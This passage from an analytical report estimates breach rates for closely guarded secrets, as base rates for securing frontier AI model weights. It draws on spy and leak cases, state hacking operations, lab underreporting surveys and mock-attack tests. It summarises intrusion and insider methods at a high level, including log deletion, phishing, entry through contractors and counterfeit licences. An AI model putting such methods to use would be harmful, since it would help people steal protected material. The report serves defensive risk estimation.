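| 2014 | 41 | 2020 | 55 |

The Federation of American Scientists obtained the figures for 2009 to 2015 through a freedom-of-information request. The figures for 2016 to 2018 come from its *37 Leak Cases Were Reported to Dept of Justice in 2016* (2017) and from Federation of American Scientists (2019). The 2019 figure is from The Intercept's *CIA Drove Spike in Media Leak Investigation Requests Under Trump* (2021), and the 2020 figure is from a Department of Justice letter.

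The jump in 2017 doesn't mean that leaking tripled. President Trump had demanded a crackdown, and the CIA alone sent 75 reports that year. The Intercept found that the CIA had opened only 41% of those cases in 2017, whereas over the previous decade it had opened 93% of cases in the same year it reported them, so it was apparently going back through old leaks. David Laufman, who supervised the Justice Department's leak investigations at the time, thought more of the reports were weak.

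There were 649 reports over the 12 years. With an average of about 4.5 million clearance holders, that is 1.2 reports per 100,000 person-years, about 200 times the rate for convicted leakers. Part of the gap exists because reports don't match leakers one to one. The NSA made two reports on the day the first Snowden story appeared, and some leaks come from congressional staff or from several officials at once. But much of the gap exists because leakers are hard to identify. According to Herbig, agencies referred 153 cases to the Justice Department between 2005 and 2009. The department opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects, but none of these cases led to an indictment.

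A leak to the press becomes known when the story appears, even if nobody finds the source, but successful spying stays hidden until someone catches the spy. The 31 spies are therefore a count of people caught, while the 649 reports are closer to a count of events. If spies were as hard to identify as leakers, the true rate of spying would be far above 0.03, but we can't use the leak figures to estimate how far. Also, most leaks are conversations, and someone who would confirm a story over the telephone might never carry files out of the building.

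### From one employee to a whole company

A low rate per person can still produce a substantial risk for an employer. If the rate is 1 breach per 100,000 person-years and a company gives 1,000 people access for five years, the expected number of breaches over those 5,000 person-years is 0.05, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.05), or 4.9%.

The next table replaces the illustrative rate with the recorded ones.

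| Basis | Events | Person-years | Rate per 100,000 | Chance for 1,000 people over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | – | – | 1 | 4.9% |
| Cleared spies and leakers, 1990–2015 | 37 | 104 million | 0.036 | 0.18% |
| Those with Top Secret clearance | 26 | 36 million | 0.071 | 0.36% |
| Reported leaks, 2009–2020 | 649 | 54 million | 1.2 | 5.8% |
| People charged at the NSA, 2011–2025 | At least 5 | 0.6 million | 0.8 | 4.1% |

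Millions of clearance holders are soldiers or contractors who rarely handle anything a foreign state would pay for, so the average holder is a poor model for someone who works with highly valuable secrets. The last row therefore covers only the NSA, which has a great deal worth stealing. Besides Snowden and Winner, prosecutors charged Harold Martin and Nghia Pho, who had both taken large amounts of material home, and Jareh Dalke, who tried to sell documents to Russia in 2022 after less than a month in the job. The size of the NSA's workforce is secret, so the row uses an assumed total of 40,000 employees and contractors.

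The resulting 0.8 per 100,000 is more than ten times the Top Secret rate. Some of that difference is a selection effect, because the NSA is in the table for its well-known breaches. Including an agency with equally valuable secrets and no public cases would have lowered the figure. The rate of known cases among people close to valuable secrets is probably between 0.07 and 0.8 per 100,000, and counting undetected cases would raise it.

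Nevo's imaginary company was 98% confident in each of 50 employees. If the 98% covers five years, it implies a rate of about 400 per 100,000 person-years, nearly 500 times the NSA figure. At the NSA rate, the chance that one of the 50 leaks the file within five years is about 0.2%, rather than 64%. The company's risk would be higher than this, because clearance holders are investigated by the government and can expect a long prison sentence if caught. Even so, a 2% figure per person needs more support than a general sense that people are unreliable.

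### Intrusions from outside

Foreign hackers have repeatedly broken into systems that American officials depend on. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, discovered that intruders had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. American officials blamed China. The files listed the relatives, debts and foreign contacts of people who had applied for clearances, which would help anyone trying to recruit them as spies.

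Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds network software, and about 18,000 customers installed it. By the time a security company discovered the operation in December 2020, the intruders had moved deeper into the networks of roughly 100 companies and nine US federal agencies.

In 2023 a Chinese group used a signing key stolen from Microsoft to forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in, and read government email at the State and Commerce departments, among others. An official review board judged the intrusion preventable, and Microsoft couldn't establish how the group had obtained the key. Although the key was tiny compared with a set of model weights, this operation is the closest to weight theft of the four described here, because the attackers took a secret file from a leading technology company that had strong reason to guard it.

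Another Chinese group, which security researchers named Salt Typhoon, had entered the networks of several American telephone companies by 2024. It collected call records and reached systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The companies were private, but the wiretap systems serve the government.

No public evidence shows that any of these operations reached a classified network. Classified networks are separate from the internet, and the best-known breach of one began with an infected USB stick. In 2008 someone plugged the stick into a military laptop in the Middle East, and it spread malicious code to both classified and unclassified networks of the US military command for the region. A Pentagon official later attributed the code to a foreign intelligence agency. Under the rule for mixed cases, this counts as an external breach with carelessness as the second cause.

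The OPM, SolarWinds and Microsoft operations give a rough breach rate for unclassified systems. They produced 12 breaches of federal agencies between 2015 and 2024, counting State and Commerce twice. The government has 24 large departments and agencies, so that is 12 breaches in 240 agency-years, or 5% a year. At that rate, a given agency has a 22% chance of being breached within five years. The estimate rests on only three operations, so chance could have made it several times too high or too low. It is more likely to be too low, because it leaves out every less famous intrusion.

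There was one acknowledged breach of classified networks in the 26 years from 2000 to 2025, which gives a rate of about 4% a year for the entire government. The rate for any single network would be much lower. This count is especially unreliable because a government that finds an intruder in its most sensitive systems has good reasons not to announce it. The difference in rates still matters for AI, because a developer that keeps its weights on internet-connected servers is more like the agencies with a 5% annual rate than like an isolated military network.

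### Accidental disclosure

In March 2025 Mike Waltz, the national security adviser, mistakenly added the editor of *The Atlantic* to a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, posted the timing of American air strikes on Yemen in the chat before they happened. The administration maintained that nothing in the chat was classified. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that some of the details matched material marked Secret, but noted that Hegseth had the authority to declassify it.

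The officials had themselves moved the conversation outside the approved systems, so no attacker had to defeat a safeguard. The equivalent at an AI company would be a researcher who copies weights to a convenient but unprotected server. The editor received the messages by mistake but published them only after the strikes, so no enemy got the information in time to use it.

The government doesn't publish a count of such accidents. The nearest figure on PERSEREC's list comes from a study of Defense Department data for fiscal 2022, which included 42,962 people whose cases were under review after a security incident. That would be about 1% of all clearance holders, many thousands of times the rate of known spying. But it isn't a rate of disclosure, because security incidents can include arrests and other personal troubles as well as mishandled documents. The figure is a measure of how much minor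 trouble a vetting system handles each year.

### Counts by cause

| Evidence | Accidental | Insider | External |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared spies and leakers who began in 1990–2015 | – | 37 | – |
| Snowden, Winner, Teixeira and Rahman | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Zhao, Schena and Laatsch, charged in 2025 | 0 | 3 alleged when charged | 0 |
| OPM, SolarWinds, the Microsoft key and Salt Typhoon | 0 | 0 | 4 operations |
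| Infected USB stick, 2008 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Signal chat, 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first row has dashes because PERSEREC's database includes only deliberate acts by Americans, which rules out accidents and foreign hackers. The figure of 37 doesn't mean that insiders cause most breaches of classified information, because it counts individuals, some of whom passed on only a few pages, while SolarWinds is a single entry that covers nine agencies. Where a foreign service recruited the insider, the second cause is external. This applies to 16 of the 67 people in Herbig's latest group, which includes people with and without clearances.

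## Single prized secrets: which held, and for how long

Most clearance holders handle ordinary secrets, while frontier model weights are more like the secret a rival state wants most. An analyst can measure how long each secret of that kind took to get out, counting from the day it existed.

Each entry below is one identifiable secret that its owner restricted and that a rival state had strong reason to want. The time a secret held starts when it came into existence, or at the earliest documented date. It ends at the first known compromise, when a rival or the public obtained the substance of the secret and not just a rumour of it. If no compromise is known, it ends when the owner disclosed the secret or stopped using it.

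### The atomic bomb

Work on the bomb began in Britain, where a government committee first met in April 1940. The physicist Klaus Fuchs joined in May 1941. According to Soviet files quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*, he first handed over material that September, so the secret had lasted about 17 months.

The Americans kept the secret no better. *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (Klehr and Haynes, 2023) describes how Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at Columbia University who was already working for Soviet military intelligence, told a Soviet courier about a radioactive bomb in March 1942. The Army set up the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, five months later.

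Counting from spring 1943, when the Los Alamos laboratory opened to design the bomb, gives almost the same answer. In October 1944, about 18 months after the opening, Theodore Hall, a physicist there, gave a Soviet contact a report on the basic science of the implosion bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Espionage* (2014), Julius Rosenberg recruited his brother-in-law David Greenglass, a Los Alamos machinist, the following month. Fuchs was also working at the laboratory.

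The project's security staff missed most of this. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that their internal history, written in 1944, concluded that prompt action had stopped any substantial leak. A list like this one compiled that year would have put the bomb among the successes. Fuchs was discovered only when American codebreakers read Soviet telegrams, and the British arrested him in early 1950. The public learned about Hall when the telegrams were released in 1995. Historians confirmed a fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, in 2019, according to *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021).

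### Cipher keys

A cipher machine scrambles messages according to a setting, called a key, which changes often. The American KL-7, introduced in 1953, was meant to resist codebreakers who knew its design, so its security depended on the keys (Rijmenants, 2025, *History TSEC/KL-7*). Its security lasted ten years, until January 1963, when Joseph Helmich, an Army warrant officer deep in debt, approached the Soviet embassy in Paris. He earned about $131,000 over two years for key lists, manuals and machine parts (Thompson, 2025, *Former Army Warrant Officer Arrested for Selling Cryptologic Information*).

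Navy radioman John Walker walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in October 1967 with the next month's keys for the naval version of the same machine. The Soviets could tell the keys were genuine by comparing them with papers from another spy, according to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014). In January 1968 Walker delivered keys for the KW-7, a different machine that dated from the early 1960s, according to Crypto Museum, so its secret had lasted about seven years.

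Walker's ex-wife reported him to the FBI in 1984. Without her report, the Navy might never have found him. Schneier (2009) quotes a thesis in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* in which Laura Heath, an Army major, found that the Navy's audits could not have detected illicit copying even in theory.

### Hacking tools, source code and designs

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. CCDCOE's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)* cites reports that someone stole the material in 2013. Nobody has established whether the thieves broke into an NSA server or found tools that an NSA employee had carelessly left on a remote computer.

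Chinese hackers had at least one of the tools before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Check Point's *Jian* traces a Chinese group's program to an American tool that existed by 2013 and that the group copied in 2014. A second Chinese group was using related tools by March 2016, according to Symantec's *Buckeye*. Check Point suggests that the first group may have captured its copy when the Americans used the tool against a Chinese network. If so, the case is a weaker guide to model weights, which a developer doesn't have to send into a rival's computers.

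The CIA lost its hacking tools to an employee. Joshua Schulte, a software developer, had quarrelled with a colleague and lost his administrator privileges, but he had secretly kept a session open on a server. On 20 April 2016 he used it to restore his access, copy the backups and delete hundreds of log files. He sent the copies to WikiLeaks, which published them as "Vault 7", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*. The tools were at least five years old, because Salon's *The CIA's cyber intelligence unit had terrible cybersecurity, inquiry finds* (2020) reported that the security company Symantec had been tracking the group that used them since 2011.

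The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) put the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range is wide because the agency did not monitor user activity on the network. It learned of the theft almost a year later, from WikiLeaks, and admitted that it might still not have known if a foreign state had quietly taken the files. It had moderate confidence that one folder, containing the finished versions of all the tools, had not been taken. That folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to export.

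In December 2009, attackers stole the source code of Gaia, the system that checks Google users' passwords. They sent an employee in China a link to a malicious website, then used his computer to reach those of developers at headquarters, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers stole Google password program*. The theft took less than two days. NDTV's *Hackers breached Google's password system* mentions a conference talk about Gaia four years before the news broke, so the system was apparently at least four years old by then.

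RSA, a security company, sells SecurID tokens, which display a new login code every minute or so. Each token computes its codes from a secret number called a seed, so anyone who steals the seeds can produce the codes. The tokens went on sale in the late 1980s. In March 2011, according to Sophos, RSA announced only that attackers had taken information related to SecurID. Ten years later, when their confidentiality agreements had expired, former staff described the theft to *Wired*. *The RSA Hack, Ten Years On* (Ladkin, 2021) summarises their account, in which a Chinese state group stole the seeds.

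Chinese hackers also obtained designs for the F-35 fighter. They got in through smaller contractors with weaker security, according to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, by the director of Palisade Research. Lockheed Martin won the development contract in October 2001, and press reports date the first intrusions to 2007.

### Secrets that held, or seemed to

In August 1939 British codebreakers obtained a German Enigma cipher machine from Poland, with instructions for breaking some of its keys. Smith (1997), in *Ultra and the Walker Case*, recounts that Germany never discovered that the British were reading its naval messages. The German naval service that investigated suspicions of a broken cipher was also responsible for the ciphers, which gave it a reason to blame something else. Britain kept the codebreaking, known as Ultra, from the public until 1974.

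Britain kept Ultra secret from Germany for the whole war but failed to keep it from the Soviet Union. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent, joined the codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park in 1942 and passed decrypted German messages to Moscow. An AI developer would count theft by any foreign state as a failure, so this report lists Ultra as having failed after three years.

The United States kept some reconnaissance satellite secrets better than others. Corona, the first American series to photograph the Soviet Union, ran from 1958 to 1972. Soviet officials knew that such satellites passed overhead, but no theft of Corona's design has come to light. President Nixon approved a later satellite, the KH-11, in 1971. In 1978 William Kampiles, a former CIA clerk, sold its manual to a Soviet officer for $3,000.

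The Air Force ordered the F-117 stealth aircraft in 1978 and acknowledged it in 1988, with no known compromise in between. A related programme was nearly compromised in 1984, when Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at Northrop, tried to sell stealth secrets to two FBI agents posing as Soviet agents.

Colossus may be the best-kept secret of all. British engineers began building this electronic computer in 1943 to help break another German cipher. According to Crypto Museum, photographs released in 2024 show that one still existed in 1963. No evidence has emerged that a rival learned its design in those 20 years.

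### How long a secret lasts

| Secret | Clock starts | Clock stops | Cause | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA hacking tool | 2013 or earlier | 2014 | Unknown | 1 |
| Atomic bomb | April 1940 | September 1941 | Insider | 1.4 |
| Ultra | August 1939 | 1942 | Insider | 3 |
| Google's Gaia | 2006 or earlier | December 2009 | External | 4 |
| CIA hacking tools | 2011 or earlier | April 2016 | Insider | 5 |
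| F-35 designs | October 2001 | 2007 | External | 6 |
| KH-11 satellite | 1971 | 1978 | Insider | 6 |
| KW-7 keys | About 1961 | January 1968 | Insider | 7 |
| KL-7 keys | 1953 | January 1963 | Insider | 10 |
| RSA's seeds | Late 1980s | March 2011 | External | About 23 |
| F-117 | 1978 | Disclosed 1988 | – | 10+ |
| Corona | 1958 | Retired 1972 | – | 14+ |
| Colossus | 1943 | Last seen 1963 | – | 20+ |

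Insiders caused all five failures before 2000 but only one of the five since. The later secrets were files on networked computers, so a thief no longer had to work for the owner.

The three secrets at the bottom complicate any average. We know that the F-117 stayed secret for at least ten years, but not how long it would have lasted if the Air Force hadn't disclosed it in 1988. Leaving it out would bias the result towards failure, and treating the disclosure as a compromise would count a breach that didn't happen. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, counts such cases for as long as they were observed, so the F-117 adds ten years of observation and no breach.

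The usual method, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, goes through the failures in order of time. At each one, it multiplies the share of secrets still safe by

1 − d/n

where n is the number still under observation just before that time and d is the number that failed then. Five of the 13 secrets failed within five years, which leaves 8/13, or 62%. Two more failed at six years, when eight were under observation, and 62% × (1 − 2/8) is 46%. The median time to compromise is the point at which the share falls to half or below, so here it is six years.

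Thirteen cases are too few to estimate the median precisely, and its 95% interval runs from about three years to well over ten. The far end of the curve is even less certain, because only RSA's seeds remain under observation after 20 years, and their failure takes the estimate from 31% to zero.

Several dates are also debatable. Individual SecurID tokens expired after a few years, so most of the stolen seeds were much less than 23 years old. Counting them as four years old would leave the median at six years but raise the five-year chance of compromise from 38% to 46%. Treating Ultra as a secret that held against Germany until the end of the war would raise the median to seven years and lower the five-year chance to 31%. The true start may be earlier for the Google, CIA and NSA files, which would lengthen their times. Any of the times would be shorter if a spy took the secret earlier and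 was never discovered.

### The successes nobody can list

The choice of cases matters more than the dates. Atomic spies and stolen CIA tools are famous because the secrets got out, while outsiders may never have heard of a secret that is still safe. Even some of the failures are little known. Rijmenants (2022), in *Joseph Helmich KL-7 for Cash Spy Case*, points out that the public hardly knows of Helmich, although he sold the KL-7's secrets years before Walker began spying.

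Adding secrets that held shows how much this could matter. Two easily found examples are the American photographic satellites Gambit (1960–1984) and Hexagon (1966–1986), neither of which has a publicly known compromise. The last two rows of the next table add hypothetical secrets that each held for 15 years.

| Secrets included | Number | Median time to compromise | Compromised within five years |
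|---|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 10 | 5.5 years | 50% |
| Plus the F-117, Corona and Colossus | 13 | 6 years | 38% |
| Plus Gambit and Hexagon | 15 | 7 years | 33% |
| Plus two imaginary successes | 17 | 10 years | 29% |
| Plus four imaginary successes | 19 | Over 10 years | 26% |

Adding six secrets that held would push the median from six years to beyond ten, where it depends almost entirely on the doubtful age of RSA's seeds. Lowering the chance of losing a secret within five years to 10% would take 50 secrets in total, if all the added ones had held, and lowering it to 5% would take 100. Totals that large are possible, since the Pentagon has run more than 100 special access programmes at a time, though few of them can have guarded something that a rival wanted as badly as the atomic bomb.

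A better test is to pick a group of secrets before looking at what happened to them, such as the four main families of American photographic satellites from the Cold War. Corona, Gambit, Hexagon and the KH-11 had one known compromise in a combined 64 years of exposure, or 1.6% a year. The 13 secrets in the original list had ten compromises in about 110 years, or 9% a year. The chance of compromise over five years is 7.5% at the satellites' rate and 36% at the list's rate.

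With only one event, the satellites' true rate could be as high as 8.7% a year, so chance may explain much of the gap. Wider access to the KW-7's keys is also a practical reason to expect a gap. Manufacturers built an estimated 38,000 of the machines, according to Crypto Museum, and every ship or office that used one needed the keys. Heath concluded that far too many people could get access to them. Comparatively few people needed a satellite's design. A developer that keeps its weights in a few closely guarded places can reasonably start with an estimate nearer the satellites' rate, while one that copies them to many data centres should start nearer 9% a year.

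## Breaches nobody noticed, and tests of guarded sites

The rates for satellites, spies and laboratories include only breaches that someone discovered. Dividing each rate by the detection fraction, d (the share of breaches that someone discovers and records), corrects for the ones nobody found.

The table applies this to the rate for spies and leakers with Top Secret clearance, and to an imaginary site with a recorded rate of 1% a year.

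| d | Multiply the rate by | Top Secret rate per 100,000 person-years | Five-year chance, 1,000 people | Five-year chance, the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.071 | 0.36% | 4.9% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.089 | 0.45% | 6.1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.71% | 9.5% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.36 | 1.8% | 22% |

If an analyst thinks 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 are equally likely values of d, using only the middle value understates the risk. The site's five-year chance of a breach averages 12.6% across the three values, compared with 9.5% at d = 0.5, because d = 0.2 raises the estimated breach rate more than d = 0.8 lowers it.

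If a record shows no thefts, the number of site-years should be multiplied by d, the chance that a theft is noticed, because a year in which a theft could have gone unnoticed is weaker evidence of safety. Dividing the count of thefts by d would leave it at zero. The American select agent register covers about 4,600 entity-years without a confirmed theft. If d is 0.2, these count as only 920, and the upper limit on the theft rate rises from 0.065% to 0.33% a year.

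### What laboratory staff leave unreported

One way to estimate d is to ask staff privately about incidents and then look for those incidents in the official records. *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* (Lessa, Succi and da Silva, 2025) used this method at a Brazilian institute that supplies laboratory animals. The 53 volunteers recalled 29 accidents between 2014 and 2019 and thought they had reported 18 of them. The records contained 16 of the 29, so d was 0.55, with a 95% interval from about 0.38 to 0.72. The records included both cases in which biological material had touched someone's eyes, nose or mouth, but none of the five scratches. When volunteers didn't report an accident, it was usually because it had seemed minor.

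*Quantifying the magnitude of hazardous incidents among laboratory staff in Kenya* surveyed 116 workers. Of the 89 who had experienced an incident, 56 (63%) had reported it.

Belgium's figure is far lower. *Laboratory-Acquired Infections in Belgium* (Willemarck, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues, 2015) used anonymous surveys and found between 75 and 94 infections from 2007 to 2012. Only two matched cases recognised by the national Fund for Occupational Diseases, which puts d at 2% or 3%. That is probably too low, because respondents had proof that the infection came from the laboratory in only about 45% of cases. Counting only those would raise d to 5% or 6%. The fund also lists recognised diseases and was never meant to register every incident.

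In the Belgian surveys, staff voluntarily reported about 65% of incidents to someone at their institution. The law required institutions to notify the labour ministry of any incident that could cause serious illness, but the ministry had received no notifications. Reports can be lost at each stage, so the reporting rates multiply. If 65% of incidents reach a safety officer and half of those reach the regulator, d is only about 0.33.

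These surveys mostly cover ordinary laboratories. Staff who work with select agents are supervised more closely, which should raise d, but they also have more to lose by admitting a mistake. Manheim and Lewis found that the select agent programme's reports omit many American incidents that the Sunshine Project, a campaign group, had uncovered for the same years. An earlier review of the medical literature had found three of their 71 high-risk events. Canadian inspectors compare laboratories' internal records with their submitted reports, but *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* acknowledges that the extent of under-reporting is still unknown. Many countries don't require reports at all, according to Chatham House's *The hidden scale of laboratory accidents* (2023).

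None of this measures d for theft. A thief has more reason to keep quiet than someone with a scratched hand, and counting vials won't reveal that a drop was taken from one.

### Spies and thieves who went unnoticed

Even a spy who is eventually caught can be missing from the count for years. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Moscow in April 1985, and the FBI arrested him in February 1994. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, first approached Soviet intelligence in 1979 and spied, with long breaks, until his arrest in February 2001. Ana Montes, a senior Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for about 16 years before her arrest in September 2001. A count of known spies at the end of 1993 would have left out all three. Ames and Montes both passed polygraph tests while they were spying, and the FBI identified Hanssen only after paying a former Russian intelligence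 officer for his file.

Such delays affect recent years most. Suppose agencies eventually catch every spy, after ten years on average, and their chance of catching any given spy is the same each year. If spies start at an even pace over 26 years, agencies will have caught 64% of them by the end, but only 21% of those who started in the last five years. Ten years may be too long an average, since the authorities arrested many of the offenders in the study by Jaros and colleagues within two years. But that study includes only people who were caught, so its average is bound to be too short.

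The Venona telegrams, Soviet intelligence messages mostly from the Second World War that American codebreakers partly deciphered, are a rare record of espionage from the spies' side. In them, the historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr counted 349 people in the United States who had covert ties to Soviet intelligence. About half are known only by code names. Prosecutors charged very few of the 349, partly because a trial could have exposed the codebreaking. They never charged Theodore Hall, a Los Alamos physicist, although the FBI had identified and questioned him. Fewer than 35 of the 349 were convicted, so d would be below 0.1 for a database based on convictions.

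Some historians object that some of the people mentioned in the telegrams may only have talked to a Soviet official without knowing he was an intelligence officer, which would make the 349 too high. But the codebreakers read only a fraction of the traffic, so they must have missed other sources. American counterintelligence was also much weaker in the 1940s than it is now. Venona is therefore better evidence of how low d can fall than of what it is today.

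Nuclear thieves were often discovered when they tried to sell what they had taken. The amounts were too small to stand out from a plant's normal material unaccounted for (MUF). Someone on site noticed the loss in two of Potter and Sokova's 17 post-Soviet cases, which gives an estimate of 12% for d, the fraction of thefts that sites detect themselves. The true fraction is probably lower, because the list leaves out thefts that no site noticed and no police force happened to find.

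For deliberate theft, therefore, d is largely a matter of judgement. It seems reasonable to calculate the result with d at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and to give the lower values more weight when the likely thief is a foreign intelligence service, which has no need to reveal what it took.

### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate d without knowing the true total. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the fish in the pond. With incidents, two independent lists replace the two catches:

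N = n₁ × n₂ / m

N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, and m is the number of incidents on both.

The Brazilian institute had 45 accidents in its official records and 29 from the questionnaires, with 16 on both lists. The estimated total is 45 × 29 / 16, or about 82. The two lists together contain 58 different accidents, so around 24 are on neither. The 95% range for the total is roughly 60 to 100. The estimate assumes that the volunteers, about 40% of the workforce, were as likely to report accidents as their colleagues.

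The method goes wrong if some incidents are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 100 incidents, half serious and half minor. Each list includes 90% of the serious ones and 10% of the minor ones, so each has 50 entries. About 41 entries will be on both, which gives an estimated total of 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. The two lists together contain about 59 incidents, so the estimate implies that only about 2 are hidden, when the real number is about 41. Estimates of theft have the same problem, because a thief skilled enough to stay off one list will probably stay off the other.

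The lists also have to be independent. Newspapers report on spies largely because prosecutors have charged them, so comparing press reports with court records would make both look nearly complete.

Matching the entries can be just as difficult. In Belgium, safety officers and occupational doctors reported 26 infections, while laboratory staff reported 68. Because the answers were anonymous, Willemarck and colleagues could not tell how many infections were in both sets of reports, and the overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 19. The formula gives a total of 93 infections if the overlap is 19, 1,768 if it is one, and no finite answer if it is zero.

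### Registers full of minor events

Strict reporting rules raise d, but they also add many minor events to the register. Canadian laboratories reported 322 exposure incidents between 2016 and 2021, involving 668 people. Nine of those people became infected, according to *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*. Counting every exposed person as infected would overstate the number of infections more than seventyfold.

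American nuclear sites have a similar record. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil nuclear sites, made 64 findings in its 2025 security inspections, 62 of them of very low significance, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. The number of findings fell by 48% from the year before. Sites may have improved, but the NRC also changed how it inspected, and it carried out 162 inspections, down from 180, partly because of a lapse in government funding.

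Both biases can be corrected together. If R is the rate of all reports, s the share that are serious, and d the detection fraction for serious events, then

true rate of serious events = R × s / d

With 40 reports a year, 5% of them serious, and half of all serious events reported, the true number of serious events is 40 × 0.05 / 0.5, or four a year. Dividing all 40 reports by 0.5 would give 80, which is 20 times too high.

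### What mock attacks measure

Staged attacks avoid the problem of undetected breaches because the organisers know how many attacks they made and which succeeded. However, these tests measure the chance that an attempt succeeds, not how many breaches occur per year.

The NRC holds force-on-force exercises every three years at each nuclear power plant and at the two American fuel plants licensed to handle large amounts of bomb-usable material. NRC inspectors study the site and, with help from special forces personnel, design attacks to probe its weaknesses. A mock adversary force then tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor or its spent fuel. At the fuel plants, the force may try to steal material instead.

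In 2025 the guards' performance was effective in 30 of 33 exercises, marginal in one and ineffective in two. Two failures in 33 is 6%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 20%. Their performance was ineffective in eight exercises between 2018 and 2025, with no more than two in any year.

The 6% failure rate is for a type of attack that the sites must prepare for, since the rules limit the attackers' equipment and tactics. The guards also know about the exercise, because the site has to provide a second guard force to take part in it. But the attackers plan using briefings and site tours that real attackers might not get. After the 2026–2028 cycle, the NRC plans to observe a single exercise run by the operator instead of running its own. Operators have less reason than the NRC to design an attack that their guards might fail to stop, so later results may not be comparable.

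The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has tested the barriers to buying radioactive material without telling the regulator in advance. Its investigators posed as companies seeking the kind used in industry and medicine, which someone could scatter with ordinary explosives.

| Year of GAO's report | Attempts to get a licence | Orders that suppliers agreed to fill |
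|---|---|---|
| 2007 | At least one succeeded | 2 of 2 |
| 2016 | 1 of 3 succeeded | 2 of 2 |
| 2022 | None made | 2 of 3 |

After the first test, the NRC suspended licensing and brought in stricter checks, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007). Those checks seem to have helped. In GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), officials who visited the fictitious companies' empty premises turned down two of the three applications. The third official accepted the investigators' assurances and approved the application. Two suppliers were then ready to deliver, but NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* notes that nothing was bought or shipped.

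In the latest test, described in GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators used counterfeit licences to buy material from two vendors, then refused the deliveries so that the material was returned safely. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* adds that a third order failed because the licence was recognised as a fake, which makes the result two successes in three rather than two in two. Across the three tests, suppliers agreed to fill six of seven orders. The 95% interval for that rate is wide, from 42% to nearly 100%, and GAO had chosen to test a step where it already suspected a weakness. As of March 2026, the NRC still had not required sellers to check such licences with the regulator.

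The Pentagon's tests are closer to the theft of a file. Its red teams, authorised hackers who play the enemy, attack weapons systems still in development. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017 and found that nearly all the major programmes tested had flaws that could defeat a weapon's mission. Two testers got into one system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team copied 100 gigabytes of data. One system kept out remote attackers but not insiders or people with physical access to the equipment.

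Finding a flaw in a development system differs from stealing a secret from one in service, and the owners had a chance to fix the flaws first. But the testers also faced limits that a real attacker wouldn't. Most tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the Pentagon test office found in fiscal 2018 that red teams were sometimes having more trouble getting in, but were still less capable than the most advanced real attackers.

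These tests also provide evidence about d, because the testers know about every intrusion they made. In some cases, including one in which the test team worked for several weeks, the operators noticed nothing. Elsewhere the alarm system correctly flagged the intruders, but it gave warnings so often that operators had stopped paying attention to them. GAO describes individual cases and gives no overall detection rate, so its findings show only that d can be close to zero for a particular system.

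### Attempts multiplied by success

The hazard for deliberate breaches is λ = A × p, where A is the number of attempts a year and p is the chance that each succeeds. The recorded rate is d × A × p, where d is the share of breaches that get recorded. A low recorded rate could mean that the defences are good, that few people have tried, or that nobody noticed the successes.

The three imaginary sites below have the same hazard of 1% a year, so each has an 82% chance of going 20 years without a breach. The last column shows what would happen if all three were attacked twice a year.

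| Site | Attempts a year | Success per attempt | Five-year chance now | Five-year chance at two attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, but rarely attacked | 0.02 | 50% | 4.9% | 99% |
| Middling | 0.1 | 10% | 4.9% | 63% |
| Strong, and often attacked | 2 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

Failed attempts can help tell these sites apart. Over 20 years the strong site would face about 40 attempts. If all 40 failed, the rule of three would put the upper limit on p at 3/40, or 7.5%. The weak site would probably have had no attempts, so its owner could learn almost nothing about its defences from its clean record. But failed attempts are usually easier to notice than successful ones, so a log full of failures is reassuring only if the owner would also have noticed a success.

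Tests can estimate p, the chance that an attack succeeds, but A, the number of attacks per year, has to be estimated from other evidence. At the 6% failure rate in the NRC's exercises, the hazard would be 0.06% a year if the whole American reactor fleet faced one comparable attack per century, and 6% a year if it faced one every year.

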